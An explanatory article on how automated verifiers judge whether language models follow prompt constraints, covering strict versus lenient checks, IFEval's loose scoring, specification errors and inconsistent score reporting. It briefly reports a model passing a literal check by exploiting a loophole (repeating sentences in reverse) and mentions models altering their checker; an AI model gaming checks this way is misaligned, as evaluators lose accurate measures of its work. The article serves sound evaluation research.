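# Strict and lenient verifiers: how reliable are automated checks that AI models follow constraints?

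## What an automated compliance check does and how it can be wrong

People who evaluate AI models often need to know whether a model followed the requirements in a prompt or policy. With thousands of responses to review, they commonly use an automated check, which is a program or a second model that marks each response as a pass or a fail. The evaluated model's score is the share of responses that pass. The check can be wrong, and two checks for the same requirement can give the same responses different scores.

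*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the IFEval benchmark, gives an example in which a user asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake". The model ends the email with those words but puts everything after "P.S." in bold, which adds a pair of asterisks on either side in the raw text. Two reasonable checks can disagree about this email. A check that compares the end of the raw text with the requested sentence fails it, while one that strips out formatting marks first passes it.

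The instruction about the cake is a constraint, a requirement that a model's output or actions can meet or break. The verifier is the program or model that decides whether a response meets the constraint. Its tolerance is how much deviation from the literal constraint it accepts, which here is four asterisks. A stricter verifier accepts fewer responses than a more lenient one for the same constraint. The compliance rate is the share of responses that meet the constraint. An evaluator sees only the observed rate, which is calculated from the verifier's verdicts. The true rate is the one an error-free check would produce.

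A verifier gives a false pass when it accepts a response that breaks the constraint, and a false fail when it rejects a response that meets it. Which check was wrong about the email depends on what the constraint means, and the code of neither check settles that. If the constraint concerns the sentence a reader sees, the exact comparison gave a false fail, which is how Zhou and colleagues class it. If the email goes to another program that searches for the exact string, the bold version breaks the constraint and the lenient check gave a false pass.

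Tolerance also causes clear errors. To get past openers such as "Sure, here it is:", the lenient check in the same paper also tests the response with its first line removed. As the check's designers point out, a response that breaks a word-count rule can then pass because some of its words have been removed.

### Two fields, opposite names

Most papers call these errors false positives and false negatives. Machine learning and software testing use the two terms in opposite senses because they define a positive result differently.

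In machine learning, a positive result means that the verifier accepts the response. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in language model training, defines a false positive as a reward for an incorrect response. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026), which presents a verifier for written instructions, uses the term the same way. In software testing, a positive result is an alarm from the test oracle, which is whatever decides whether a program's output is correct. Testers want the oracle to raise an alarm when the program goes wrong, so *An Empirical Validation of Oracle Improvement* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2019) uses "false positive" for rejecting a correct program state and "false negative" for accepting a faulty one.

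| | Response meets the constraint | Response breaks the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier accepts** | Correct pass | False pass (machine learning: false positive; software testing: false negative or missed fault) |
| **Verifier rejects** | False fail (machine learning: false negative; software testing: false positive or false alarm) | Correct fail |

This clash in terminology can lead readers to take a finding to mean its opposite. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a suite of tasks in which coding agents revive old software. Its audit found 28 verifier defects, including 24 false negatives and 2 false positives. The paper uses these terms in the machine-learning sense, so the 24 false negatives denied credit for good work, though a software tester might think they let bad work through. The researchers had at first blamed the model in 27 of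 the 28 cases. This mistake is easy to make because a false fail and a real failure look the same in a table of scores.

Reading the check more carefully may not help much. Jahangirova and colleagues asked 39 participants to examine assertions, which are conditions that a programmer writes into the code and that should hold whenever execution reaches them. Asked whether each assertion could produce a false pass, a false fail or neither, the participants were right 29% of the time.

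### Verifiers as sets of accepted responses

For a given prompt, let C be the set of possible model responses that meet the constraint, and let A be the set that the verifier accepts. False passes are responses in A but not in C, and false fails are responses in C but not in A.

In software testing, an oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct (A ⊆ C) and complete if it accepts everything that is correct (C ⊆ A). A sound verifier gives no false passes, and a complete one gives no false fails. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define both properties by comparison with a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, and they concede that nobody has such an oracle outside trivial cases. The papers from both fields use at least these two terms in the same sense.

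Either property is easy to achieve alone. A verifier that accepts everything is complete, and one that rejects everything is sound. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models write verifiers for agent tasks, found that some generated verifiers rejected every test case for their task. Such verifiers would catch every violation, but they would also reject all correct work.

One verifier is stricter than another when the set of responses it accepts is a proper subset of the set the other accepts. IFEval's strict and lenient verifiers fit this definition because the lenient one accepts a response if the original or any of several edited versions passes the strict check. On any batch of responses, the compliance rate under the stricter verifier is no higher than under the lenient one. Compared with the lenient verifier, the stricter one adds no false passes and removes no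 false fails.

Which of two models scores higher can still depend on the check. Suppose one model always writes the cake sentence but puts it in bold in 30 emails out of 100, while another never uses bold but omits the sentence in 20. They score 70% and 80% under the exact comparison, but 100% and 80% when the check ignores formatting.

*Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) ranks test oracles by the same nesting, which it calls power. Oracle A is at least as powerful as oracle B if B passes every test that A passes. The paper compares only complete oracles, which never reject correct behavior, so every additional rejection exposes a real fault and the stricter oracle is better at finding faults. The evaluator of a language model cannot assume completeness, so a stricter check's extra rejections may be mistakes. In an example from the paper, an oracle that expects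 1⅓ rejects a program's output of 1.3334, although the application needs no more precision than that.

In many pairs of verifiers, neither is stricter than the other. Suppose one check strips asterisks but requires the capital letters, and another ignores capitals but does not strip asterisks. The first passes the bold sentence and fails "p.s. i do like the cake", while the second does the reverse. Which check gives the higher pass rate depends on whether the model more often adds bold or drops capitals. Staats and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a toy program that sets one variable wrongly on one input and a different variable wrongly on another. An oracle that checks only one of the variables catches only one of the faults. For such pairs, they compare how likely each oracle is to catch a fault on a randomly chosen test. This comparison works for any pair, but its result applies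 only to the set of tests being sampled.

Overlap of this kind probably occurs in widely used software. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of verifiers for mathematical answers, which tested four configurations on mathematically identical rewrites of the reference answer. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and every rejection was a false fail. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of them. If one verifier accepts everything another accepts, their disagreement rate equals the gap between their acceptance rates, and the widest gap among the four is 41.4 points. So if the disagreeing pair belongs to the four, each must accept some rewrites that the other rejects.

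Improving a verifier can therefore mean making it stricter about some responses and more lenient about others. A check that searches for the cake sentence anywhere in the raw text accepts an email that mentions it halfway through and ends with something else, and it rejects the bold version. To fix the check, a programmer has to make it reject some responses it now accepts and accept others it now rejects. Jahangirova and colleagues call these changes strengthening and weakening an assertion, and their procedure for improving an oracle uses both.

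### Rules, judging models and executed code

Verifiers come in three broad kinds. The first applies fixed rules, for example by counting words, searching for commas or comparing strings. The second is a judging model, a language model that reads the response and the constraint and decides whether the response complies. Judging models can check constraints that no short rule captures, such as "keep a friendly tone". The third runs code that a model has written, or inspects the actions an agent (a model that uses tools) took and the state in which it left a system.

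Gupta and Joshi conclude in their survey that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it is rule-based or a language model. In one study they cite, a rule-based checker had 10.4% false fails and no false passes on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, while a language model in the same role had 16.2% false fails and 33.6% false passes. Another model-based verifier, tested on different data, had a false-pass rate of only 2.0% but rejected 39.2% of correct responses. Gupta and Joshi measure false passes as a share of incorrect responses and false fails as a share of correct ones, so an evaluator who wants the true compliance rate has to correct the observed rate for both.

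Errors can enter before the comparison starts. Gupta and Joshi identify four sources of error: a wrong or incomplete reference answer, the step that extracts and normalises the relevant part of the response, the checker itself, and any access that lets the model alter the checker or its environment. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives a clear example of faulty extraction, in which a mathematics verifier accepts wrong answers because the right number appears earlier in the text.

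The verifier in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* also makes errors for several reasons. It first has a language model split the instruction into separate constraints. Of the 18 false fails in its evaluation, 12 occurred because the language model misjudged a question of meaning. Four more occurred when the verifier failed to generate a checker and fell back on a judging model, which answered incorrectly. In one case the verifier invented a constraint that was not in the instruction, so even checking it correctly would have given the wrong result.

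### The oracle problem

Software testers faced these difficulties decades before language models. Barr and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to William Howden in 1978. In a 1981 passage that the testing writer Michael Bolton quotes on DevelopSense, Howden described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking whether output is correct. It could be tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results or informal descriptions of requirements.

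Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Nontestable Programs* (1980) disputed that testers can normally count on having an oracle, a way to tell whether a program's output is correct. Some programs are written to find an answer that nobody has yet, so there is nothing to compare their output with. Weyuker observed that testers then rely on partial oracles. Cem Kaner gives an example in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*. Few people know offhand what 1.465732 times 2.74312 is, but anyone can reject 7,000,000. The difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour became known as the oracle problem.

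Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 on test oracles, which are ways to decide whether a program behaved correctly, and sorted them into four groups. The largest group, with 317 publications, covers specified oracles, which judge a program against a formal description of what it should do. Another 245 cover derived oracles, which judge it against other material, such as an earlier version of the program, a second program written by a separate team, or a metamorphic relation (a known relation between the results of two related inputs). Implicit oracles, with 76 publications, catch faults that are obvious in almost any program, such as crashes. The remaining 56 deal with cases where no automatic oracle exists and a person must decide. Constraints on language models range from "use no commas", which is close to a specification, to "sound professional", which a person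 mostly has to judge.

They formally define an oracle as a partial function, which means it may return no verdict for some inputs. A verifier can also fail to return a verdict, for instance when it crashes on malformed output. Its coverage is the share of inputs on which it returns a verdict. An evaluator who counts missing verdicts as fails without saying so in effect makes the verifier stricter.

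Kaner goes further than Weyuker and drops the idea that an oracle tells a tester whether a program passed. Kaner instead treats an oracle as a tool that helps a person decide, and that sometimes points to the wrong decision, either a "miss" or a "false alarm". This reasoning comes from Doug Hoffman, who argued in 1998 that both mistakes are inevitable because nobody can fully describe the state of a system before or after a test. If a program adds 2 and 2 and returns 4 after ten hours, a check on the sum misses the delay. A check on timing raises a false alarm when a working printer delivers a page late because another computer had sent it a long document.

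Bolton adds on DevelopSense that output is correct only relative to some model or principle, and that incorrect output can be perfectly acceptable. A desktop clock that drifts slightly and resets itself every minute is almost never exactly right, but its owner does not care. Bolton also holds that no number of passing tests can prove a program correct. This objection applies less to a single compliance verdict than to a tested program, because a finished response is a fixed piece of text and a check can prove, for example, that it contains no comma. The objection applies fully when an evaluator uses the checked responses to predict how the model will behave on new prompts.

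Language models have since become oracles themselves. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) reviewed 83 studies in which a model either writes the oracle or acts as one, and asked what a person could cite to defend each verdict. They distinguish seven sources of authority. Six have counterparts in the survey by Barr and colleagues, including a specification, a separate implementation and a human's criteria. The seventh is whatever the model absorbed in training. In just over half of the studies, verdicts are reached without a specification. Mughal and Bilal stress that "LLM as a judge" describes how a system produces a verdict and gives no reason to trust it. If a judging model passes the bold cake sentence because a written guideline says that formatting does not count, anyone who disagrees can read and dispute the guideline, but without a guideline they can only dispute the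 model's opinion.

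## Writing down what counts as compliance

As with the bold cake sentence, a verdict can be wrong only relative to a stated requirement, so an evaluator has to write the requirement down before choosing how much deviation to accept.

Writing down what counts as compliance separates verifier errors from specification errors, which look alike in a score. A verifier error means the requirement is sound but the code doesn't check it correctly. A specification error means the requirement itself is ambiguous, impossible to meet or not what its author meant, even if the code works well. A programmer can fix a verifier error alone, but fixing a specification error takes a decision from whoever wanted the constraint, and often a new prompt.

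Yuan (2026), in *Logical AI OS*, examined a system that reads requests such as "list five points" from Chinese prompts and checks the answers by rule. An audit of 94 violations that the checker had reported for requests about the structure of an answer found that only 30 of the verdicts were right. In 49 cases the checker measured the answer wrongly, for instance by failing to recognise a numbered list as a list. In the other 15 the system misread the prompt, so the checker tested for something the user had not asked for. Two language models did the auditing and the counts come from one of them, so the exact split is uncertain.

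### Flawed items in IFEval

Zhou and colleagues built IFEval from instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count, but some of its 541 prompts contain faults of both kinds. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) corrected the prompts before building a new benchmark on them. They describe the flawed prompts as few, but they list revisions to 49, about 9% of the total.

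One fault was an error in the verifier. A prompt required the "#" character at least four times, but the verifier could count only the letters a to z. The prompt was clear, so the researchers extended the verifier to count any character.

Most of the other faults lay in the prompts or in their fit with the code:

- One prompt asked for exactly six asterisks between two travel itineraries and then printed seven as the example.
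- Five prompts contradicted the checker's settings. In one, the text asked for the letter "o" at least six times, while the checker accepted only responses with fewer than six.
- Twenty-nine prompts asked for all capitals or all lowercase without mentioning that the answer had to be in English, which the checker also tested.
- Six prompts were impossible. They told the model to repeat the request word for word and to avoid commas, although the request contained commas.

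Dong and colleagues usually changed the prompt to fit the code. For example, they rewrote the request for at least six o's as a request for fewer than six. That is reasonable in a benchmark, where nobody needs the text to have a particular number of o's. An evaluator checking compliance with a real policy would have to change the code instead.

### A procedure

An evaluator can look for these faults before writing any code:

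1. State the purpose of the constraint: who or what will use the response, and what goes wrong if the response breaks the constraint.
2. List deviations from the literal wording that leave the purpose intact and deviations that defeat it. Include responses that satisfy the wording but defeat the purpose.
3. Decide the borderline cases in writing, as general rules, before scoring any model.
4. Compare the prompt with the verifier, and confirm that the prompt tells the model everything the verifier will enforce.
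5. Confirm that at least one response can satisfy all the constraints at once.

General rules resolve more disagreements than case-by-case rulings do. The two auditors of Yuan's checker initially disagreed on 27 verdicts, mostly over a few conventions, such as whether punctuation counts toward length. One auditor changed 8 answers after reading the other's reasons. Yuan then ruled on the conventions but not on individual answers, and the auditors agreed on the remaining 19. Yuan notes that this agreement shows that people or models can apply the rules consistently, but adds no independent evidence that the verdicts are right.

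The timing matters because conventions can change conclusions. Yuan compared two ways of repairing a non-compliant answer. One met a standard for winning, fixed in advance, under the original checker but not under the corrected one. Yuan reported both results, but an evaluator who settles conventions after seeing the scores could pick the ones that give the preferred result.

To check that prompts and verifiers matched, Dong and colleagues gave a language model each prompt with the verifier's source code and asked it to flag mismatches. During development, it caught 898 of 900 prompts to which they had deliberately added errors. They designed it to flag too much rather than too little, so a person would still need to review what it flags. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, applies a similar test in its final review, which requires the instruction to state every graded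 behaviour or the reference material to imply it.

### "Answer in at most 100 words"

Suppose a company wants short answers on a help page so that customers read them to the end. An answer of 103 words still serves that purpose, but one of 300 defeats it. The borderline cases are about which text to count.

Hyphenated words are the simplest case. GNU's *What Constitutes a Word or Symbol?*, part of a programming guide, describes a counter that treats a hyphen like a space and so counts "multiply-by-seven" as three words. According to WordCount's *Do hyphenated words count as one word?*, a page from the maker of an online word counter, Microsoft Word and Google Docs would count it as one. An answer that includes "state-of-the-art" might have 98 words by the second method and 101 by the first. No customer would notice the difference, so either method serves the purpose, but counting the compound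 as one word matches the tools people use to check their own writing.

Headings should count toward a word limit because customers spend time reading them, but the marks that format them should not. Some published checks count both. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) split the whole visible output at spaces and line breaks and count every piece. A "#" in front of a heading then counts as a word, as does the dash in front of each bullet point, so the dashes in a ten-item list use up ten words of the limit. They defend the rule as transparent and reproducible, and acknowledge that other counting rules could change the compliance rates.

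Word counts mean little in code. Splitting at spaces gives one word for "x=a+b" and five for "x = a + b". The company could exclude code blocks from the word count and limit them by number of lines instead.

A closing courtesy line such as "Let me know if you'd like more detail" adds eight words. Leaving it out of the count makes the check more lenient when the limit is a maximum and stricter when it is a minimum. Yuan excluded courtesies and duplicated sentences after finding that some answers reached a required length only because of them. With these excluded, the rewritten answers complied for 55 of the 72 prompts with length requests, down from 62. Customers read the courtesy line on the help page, so it should count there.

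The company can now put the decisions in the prompt: "Answer in at most 100 words, including headings and any closing line but not code. A hyphenated compound counts as one word." It should also specify which part of the text the limit covers. *VerIF* (2025), which uses a language model to draft checks, tells the model to specify whether a 300-word limit covers the entire text or one section.

The rules depend on the purpose of the limit. If the answer had to fit a panel of set size on a screen, code and courtesies would count too. Setting the limit in words would then be a specification error, because the panel holds a fixed number of characters and words vary in length.

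Adding conventions to a prompt can also change how models behave. Zhan and colleagues worded the same request for an exact word count in several ways and used the same verifier throughout. Nine models complied 54.9% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words", 48.2% with a longer version, and 36.7% when the number came at the end of the sentence. In a separate comparison of eleven models, switching to "Use no word count except N" reversed the order of 24.1% of model pairs. The exact wording is therefore part of the specification, and evaluators should publish it with the counting rule.

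### "Use no commas"

If the response goes into a file where commas separate the columns, every comma in it starts a new column, including those in numbers, quotations and code. The right check is therefore a search for the character, with no exceptions.

If a teacher uses a no-comma rule to test whether a student's writing assistant can produce short, simple sentences, a comma in "1,000" or in a quotation does no harm. The evaluator could exempt numbers and quotations, but the verifier would then have to identify them reliably, and each exemption could introduce new errors. It is simpler to tell the model to write "1000" and avoid quoting, so that the verifier only has to search for commas.

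That solution fails when the task itself needs commas. In most programming languages, a function call with two arguments contains a comma, so a prompt that asks for such code has to exempt code blocks or drop the ban. Dong and colleagues faced the same choice with the six impossible IFEval prompts and dropped the ban. Exempting the repeated request would have kept both constraints, but the verifier would have had to detect where the repetition ended.

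### Requirements without a settled meaning

What counts as using Markdown, a way of formatting plain text with symbols, is less clear than what counts as a comma. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the checking code for *CCTU*, a benchmark of 200 tasks in which models use tools under constraints. For one task, the code accepted a response as Markdown only if it contained a heading, a list and emphasised text. Human reviewers relaxed the check to require any one of them.

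The original check failed answers that met the request on any ordinary understanding of it. But the relaxed version is also a convention, because plain paragraphs are valid Markdown too. An evaluator who wants headings would do better to ask for them. The reviewers revised the checking code for 54 of the 200 tasks and changed the task or its constraints in 44. Some of the code mixed up separate constraints. For example, a check for JSON, a structured data format, also counted words, so an overlong answer could fail twice for one fault.

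A strict verifier does not make up for a vague requirement. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) used a verifier prompted to judge conservatively. In a manual review of a sample, every disagreement with the verifier was a case where it had been too cautious about a stylistic or underspecified constraint, such as conciseness. A compliance rate from such a check depends partly on how the verifier interprets "concise".

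### Whether any response can comply

Constraints that are reasonable on their own can be impossible to satisfy together. In *CCTU*, one generated task required an answer that was entirely JSON and also ended with a period. Another allowed only one tool call for a question that needed two.

The risk that constraints can't all be satisfied together grows quickly with their number. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) drew combinations from a pool of 36 constraints and rejected those that no response could satisfy. The rejection rate was about 32% for combinations of four and 98% for combinations of twelve. Without such a filter, most prompts that combine many constraints at random will be impossible to satisfy.

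Vasileva also deliberately tested impossible prompts, such as one that banned the letter "e" but required the word "telephone". No response met every constraint. When a required word contained the banned letter, models included the word 73–100% of the time and obeyed the letter ban at most 7% of the time. On such prompts, the score for a single constraint shows which requirement a model gives up, but is little evidence of whether the model could have met that requirement alone.

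An evaluator can show that constraints are compatible with a single compliant response, checked by hand in case the verifier passed it wrongly. A low pass rate does not show that constraints conflict. For example, *ComplexIF* (2026), another instruction-following benchmark, includes a constraint that requires a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve models failed it in all 369 attempts, but Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 4 of 31 tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2.

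A stored example can also reveal that a verifier has changed. After *ComplexIF* updated its checkers, the reference responses for three tasks no longer passed. *ComplexIF* kept the tasks and counted them as failures for every model. This treats the models alike, but it understates their compliance if the new checkers are wrong.

### Literal and purposive readings

The procedure starts from the purpose of a constraint, but some evaluators prefer to enforce its literal wording. Literal enforcement is predictable, since two people who split the same text at spaces will get the same word count, and a developer can work out in advance what will pass. Enforcing the purpose comes closer to what users want, but somebody has to judge each unusual case.

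A model can also pass a literal check by exploiting a loophole. One of Vasileva's constraints required seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end. Claude 4.7 Opus wrote seven different sentences and failed because two pairs that should have matched in length each differed by one word. Vasileva counts Llama's output as compliant because the specification did not require the sentences to differ.

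Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked 115 people and four language models to judge whether characters in short scenarios had broken a rule. In one scenario, a restaurant banned dogs to prevent disturbance from unruly pets. Bringing in a blind customer's well-trained guide dog breaks the rule's wording but not its purpose, while bringing in a naughty pet monkey does the reverse. Both wording and purpose affected the judgements of the people and of every model. A verifier that checks only one of them will therefore differ from ordinary judgement in some cases.

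The same experiment shows why relying on judgement is difficult. People's ratings of the same case varied about twice as much as repeated ratings from GPT-4o or Claude 3. A judging model that gives the same verdict every time may therefore hide disagreement among the people whose intentions it is supposed to reflect.

Evaluators can often write rules with their purpose in mind and then apply them literally. Vasileva reviewed 55,962 reported failures from an earlier version of the benchmark and judged 5,733 of them to be wrong. In 3,721 of these, the model had met the constraint in its main text and then broken it in a comment. A typical response avoided the letter "j" in its main text and ended with a note that it had not used the letter "j". A literal reader could defend the failing verdict, because the response does contain a "j". Vasileva had models put the final answer between marked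 tags and scored only that part. The check was still literal, but the prompt now specified which text it covered.

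## Checks by fixed rules, scored strictly and loosely

A check by fixed rules applies the same test to every response, so it accepts small deviations only if a programmer writes that into the code. IFEval made one way of doing this standard. For IFEval, Zhou and colleagues defined 25 types of constraint that a short program can check, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a ban on commas, and put one to three of them into each of 541 prompts. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), which used IFEval to test models that predict several words at a time, reports a total of 834 constraints.

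Every constraint gets a strict verdict and a loose one. Zhou and colleagues report both at two levels, so each set of responses has four scores. The prompt-level score is the share of prompts for which the response meets every constraint. The instruction-level score is the share of constraints met across all prompts.

### The eight versions

The strict check tests the response exactly as the model wrote it. The loose check also tests edited versions of it, using three edits:

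1. Delete the asterisks, which mark bold and italic text in Markdown.
2. Delete the first line, which may be an opener such as "Sure, here it is:".
3. Delete the last line, which may be a closer such as "Hope it helps."

Each of the three edits can be applied or not, which gives eight versions of the response, including the unedited text. A constraint passes loosely if at least one of the eight passes the strict check. Because the unedited text is one of them, every strict pass is also a loose pass, so the loose score can't be lower than the strict score. This also holds at the prompt level, since a response that meets every constraint strictly also meets every one loosely.

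The code from Google Research (2024) tries the eight versions separately for each constraint, so different constraints can pass on different versions. Suppose a prompt asks for at least 100 words and no commas, and the response has exactly 100 words, including the four-word opener "Sure, here it is:". The full text passes the word count. The response passes the comma check once the opener is removed, which leaves only 96 words. It therefore passes the whole prompt loosely, even though no single version meets both constraints.

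A response can pass this way even when the prompt is impossible to satisfy. Dong and colleagues give the example of a flawed IFEval prompt that required the model to repeat a sentence containing commas word for word and also to use no commas. If a response repeats the sentence on its first line and then answers without commas, the unedited text passes the repetition check and the text without its first line passes the comma check.

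This code counts everything up to the next line break as one line, which in much model output means a whole paragraph. Deleting the first and last lines of an answer made of three 90-word paragraphs leaves 90 words, so the 270-word answer passes a 100-word limit. If a response ends with a line break, the code treats the empty space after it as the last line, so the closing remark stays in every version. Two responses that look identical on screen can therefore get different loose verdicts.

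The code never passes a version with no text left, so a one-line answer that contains commas can't pass the comma ban when its only line is removed.

### Right and wrong rescues

The loose check was meant for cases like the bold cake sentence. If the email is for a human reader, deleting the asterisks corrects a false fail.

An answer for the help page, which has a 100-word limit, might have 104 words and end with the line "Let me know if you'd like more detail". It passes the loose check because it has 96 words without that line. This is a false pass, since the company had decided that closing lines count toward the limit.

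An answer whose only comma is in the opening line "Sure, here it is:" also passes the loose check, because one of the versions checked omits the first line. The verdict is the same whether the answer goes straight into a comma-separated file, which makes the pass false, or a person copies only the text below the opener, in which case the comma does no harm.

Some IFEval constraints explicitly forbid text that the loose check's edits remove. One type requires the response to end with an exact phrase and no other words after it, but a response that adds "Hope it helps." on a new line after the phrase passes the loose check. Another tells the model to say nothing before repeating the request, but a response with an opener on its first line passes once that line is deleted. A third requires the entire output to be JSON. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention*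 (2025) points out that correct JSON after an introductory sentence fails the strict check and passes the loose one. A program that expected JSON would stop with an error at the introduction.

The loose check cannot pass a response that is too short, because all three of its edits delete text and so never raise the word count. For a constraint such as "at least 100 words", the strict and loose verdicts therefore always agree. For "450 to 500 words", the loose check may pass a 510-word response that fails the strict check, but it will never pass a 440-word one.

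This asymmetry can favour one model over another. Suppose two models each miss a required word range in 10 answers out of 100. The first adds a closing line that takes it over the maximum, and the second stops a few words short of the minimum. Both score 90% under strict scoring, but under loose scoring the first scores 100% and the second still scores 90%.

A comment in Google Research's code describes the loose check as an upper bound for following instructions. The loose score is never lower than the strict score, but it can be lower than the true compliance rate, because the strict check may wrongly reject a response that none of the three edits repairs. The strict score can also be higher than the true rate, because a fixed rule can wrongly pass unedited text.

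### Matching the edits to the constraint

These errors arise because the loose check applies the same three edits to every type of constraint. The remedy is to use only edits that are safe for the constraint being checked, meaning that the edited response meets the constraint exactly when the original does. If the strict check gives no false passes and accepts a safely edited response, then that response complies, and so does the original. Safe edits can therefore remove false fails without adding false passes.

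The table applies this test to six constraints, assuming ordinary prose that people read with its formatting displayed.

| Constraint | Deleting asterisks | Deleting the first or last line |
|---|---|---|
| At most 100 words | Safe | Unsafe: lowers the count |
| At least 100 words | Safe | Unsafe, but cannot turn a fail into a pass |
| No commas | Safe | Unsafe: may remove the only comma |
| All lowercase | Safe | Unsafe: may remove the only capital |
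| End with an exact sentence | Safe | Unsafe: may remove words that follow the sentence |
| Exactly three bullet points | Unsafe: may remove the bullet markers | Unsafe: may remove a bullet point |

Deleting a line fails the test in every row. It is safe only if the specification exempts openers and closers from the constraint, and even then the program has to guess whether it is deleting an opener or a first paragraph. An evaluator can avoid that guess by having the model put its final answer between tags, as Vasileva did.

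Deleting asterisks is safe only where they are formatting. In arithmetic, it turns "3*4" into "34". According to *ComplexIF*, the check for nested bullet points in IFBench, a successor to IFEval, fails any response that uses an asterisk outside a bullet marker, for example to make a word bold. Deleting every asterisk would also remove the bullet markers, so the program would have to recognise bold text and remove only its asterisks.

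Even safe edits work badly as alternatives to the original text, because alternatives can only add passes. Suppose a word counter splits text at spaces and so counts each bullet marker as a word. A list of five bullet points with 95 real words then meets a 100-word minimum. Deleting the asterisks gives the correct count of 95, but the loose check still passes the list because the unedited version passed. If the program instead deletes the asterisks first and checks only the result, the list fails, as it should. Compared with checking only the original text, this method is stricter about lists padded by bullet markers and more lenient about bold sentences.

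### Scores on IFEval and IFBench

Zhou and colleagues tested two models in 2023, with these results in percent:

| Model | Prompt-level strict | Prompt-level loose | Instruction-level strict | Instruction-level loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.89 | 79.30 | 83.57 | 85.37 |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.07 | 46.95 | 55.76 | 59.11 |

At the prompt level, GPT-4's scores correspond to passing 416 of the 541 prompts on the strict check and 429 on the loose one. For PaLM 2 S, the counts are 233 and 254. The loose check therefore passed 13 more responses from GPT-4 and 21 more from PaLM 2 S. The scores don't show how many of these 34 changes were right, but someone could find out by reading the responses. Any evaluator who runs both checks can do the same, and there are usually few responses to read.

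Models have since scored close to the maximum on IFEval. LLM Reference, a site that collects published benchmark results, listed a top score of 96.8% in October 2026. If that is a prompt-level score, the model failed about 17 prompts, fewer than the 49 that Dong and colleagues revised.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built IFBench because they found that models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types. IFBench has 300 prompts and 58 new constraint types, such as "Maintain a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences", and keeps the strict and loose checks. In 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, now ranks Grok 4.3 (Medium) first on its *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard, with a loose score of 83.3%.

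The gap between strict and loose scores varies from model to model. *ComplexIF* gives all four IFBench scores for seven open-weight models. At the prompt level, the loose check added 0.7 points for Qwen3.5 27B (2 of 300 prompts) and 6.0 points for Gemma 4 12B (18 of 300). Gemma 4 12B trailed Qwen3.5 27B by 7.0 points on the strict score but only 1.7 on the loose one.

Two models sometimes swap places between strict and loose scoring. Qwen3.5 27B led Qwen3.6 27B by 44.0% to 43.3% on the strict score and trailed it by 44.7% to 45.7% on the loose one. These differences are well within the sampling error, which is about 5.6 points either way for scores near 45%, according to *ComplexIF*. An older pair of IFEval scores also reverses. In *Sabiá-3 Technical Report*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2024) found GPT-4o ahead of Llama-3.1 405B by 88.4% to 88.0% on the loose score and behind it by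 83.7% to 85.6% on the strict one. GPT-4o's loose lead is about two prompts, and Llama's strict lead is about ten. Which model follows instructions better depends partly on whether GPT-4o's extra loose passes had failed the strict check because of bold type or because they really broke the instructions, which can't be determined from the scores.

### Which score do reports quote?

Most recent papers and leaderboards that quote IFEval or IFBench name the score they use, but they have not settled on one:

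- **Prompt-level strict:** *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses this score for both benchmarks. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* uses it for IFEval in its main text and gives the other three in an appendix.
- **Strict at both levels:** *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports this pair for both benchmarks.
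- **Instruction-level loose:** *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) uses it for IFEval.
- **Prompt-level loose:** Two leaderboards publish this score for IFBench, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* and Liquid AI's *IFBench* explain.
- **The average of all four:** *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) report it for IFEval. So does the software documented in Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, part of a collection from the UK AI Security Institute.

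The choice of score can change a result by more than many of the improvements that papers report. GPT-4's responses from 2023 score 76.9% on the prompt-level strict measure, 79.3% on the prompt-level loose measure, 81.3% on the average and 85.4% on the instruction-level loose measure. For PaLM 2 S, the lowest and highest scores are 16 points apart.

*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* calls averaging the four scores the standard protocol, but Zhou and colleagues report them separately and treat the loose criterion as a complement to the strict one. Averaging the two prompt-level scores gives half credit to each response that passes only the loose check. Including the instruction-level scores mixes shares of prompts with shares of constraints, so the average is not a share of either.

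*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* abbreviates its prompt-level score as "Acc_ins", which readers familiar with IFEval could easily mistake for the instruction-level score.

Some published scores have no label. LLM Reference lists 96.66% on IFEval for Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B, a figure from the developer's own description of the model, but doesn't specify which IFEval score it is. The same list labels Sarvam-105B's result as prompt-level strict. The main results tables in the IFBench paper give one unlabelled number per benchmark. LabIndex, an independent index of benchmarks, records the paper's scores as prompt-level loose.

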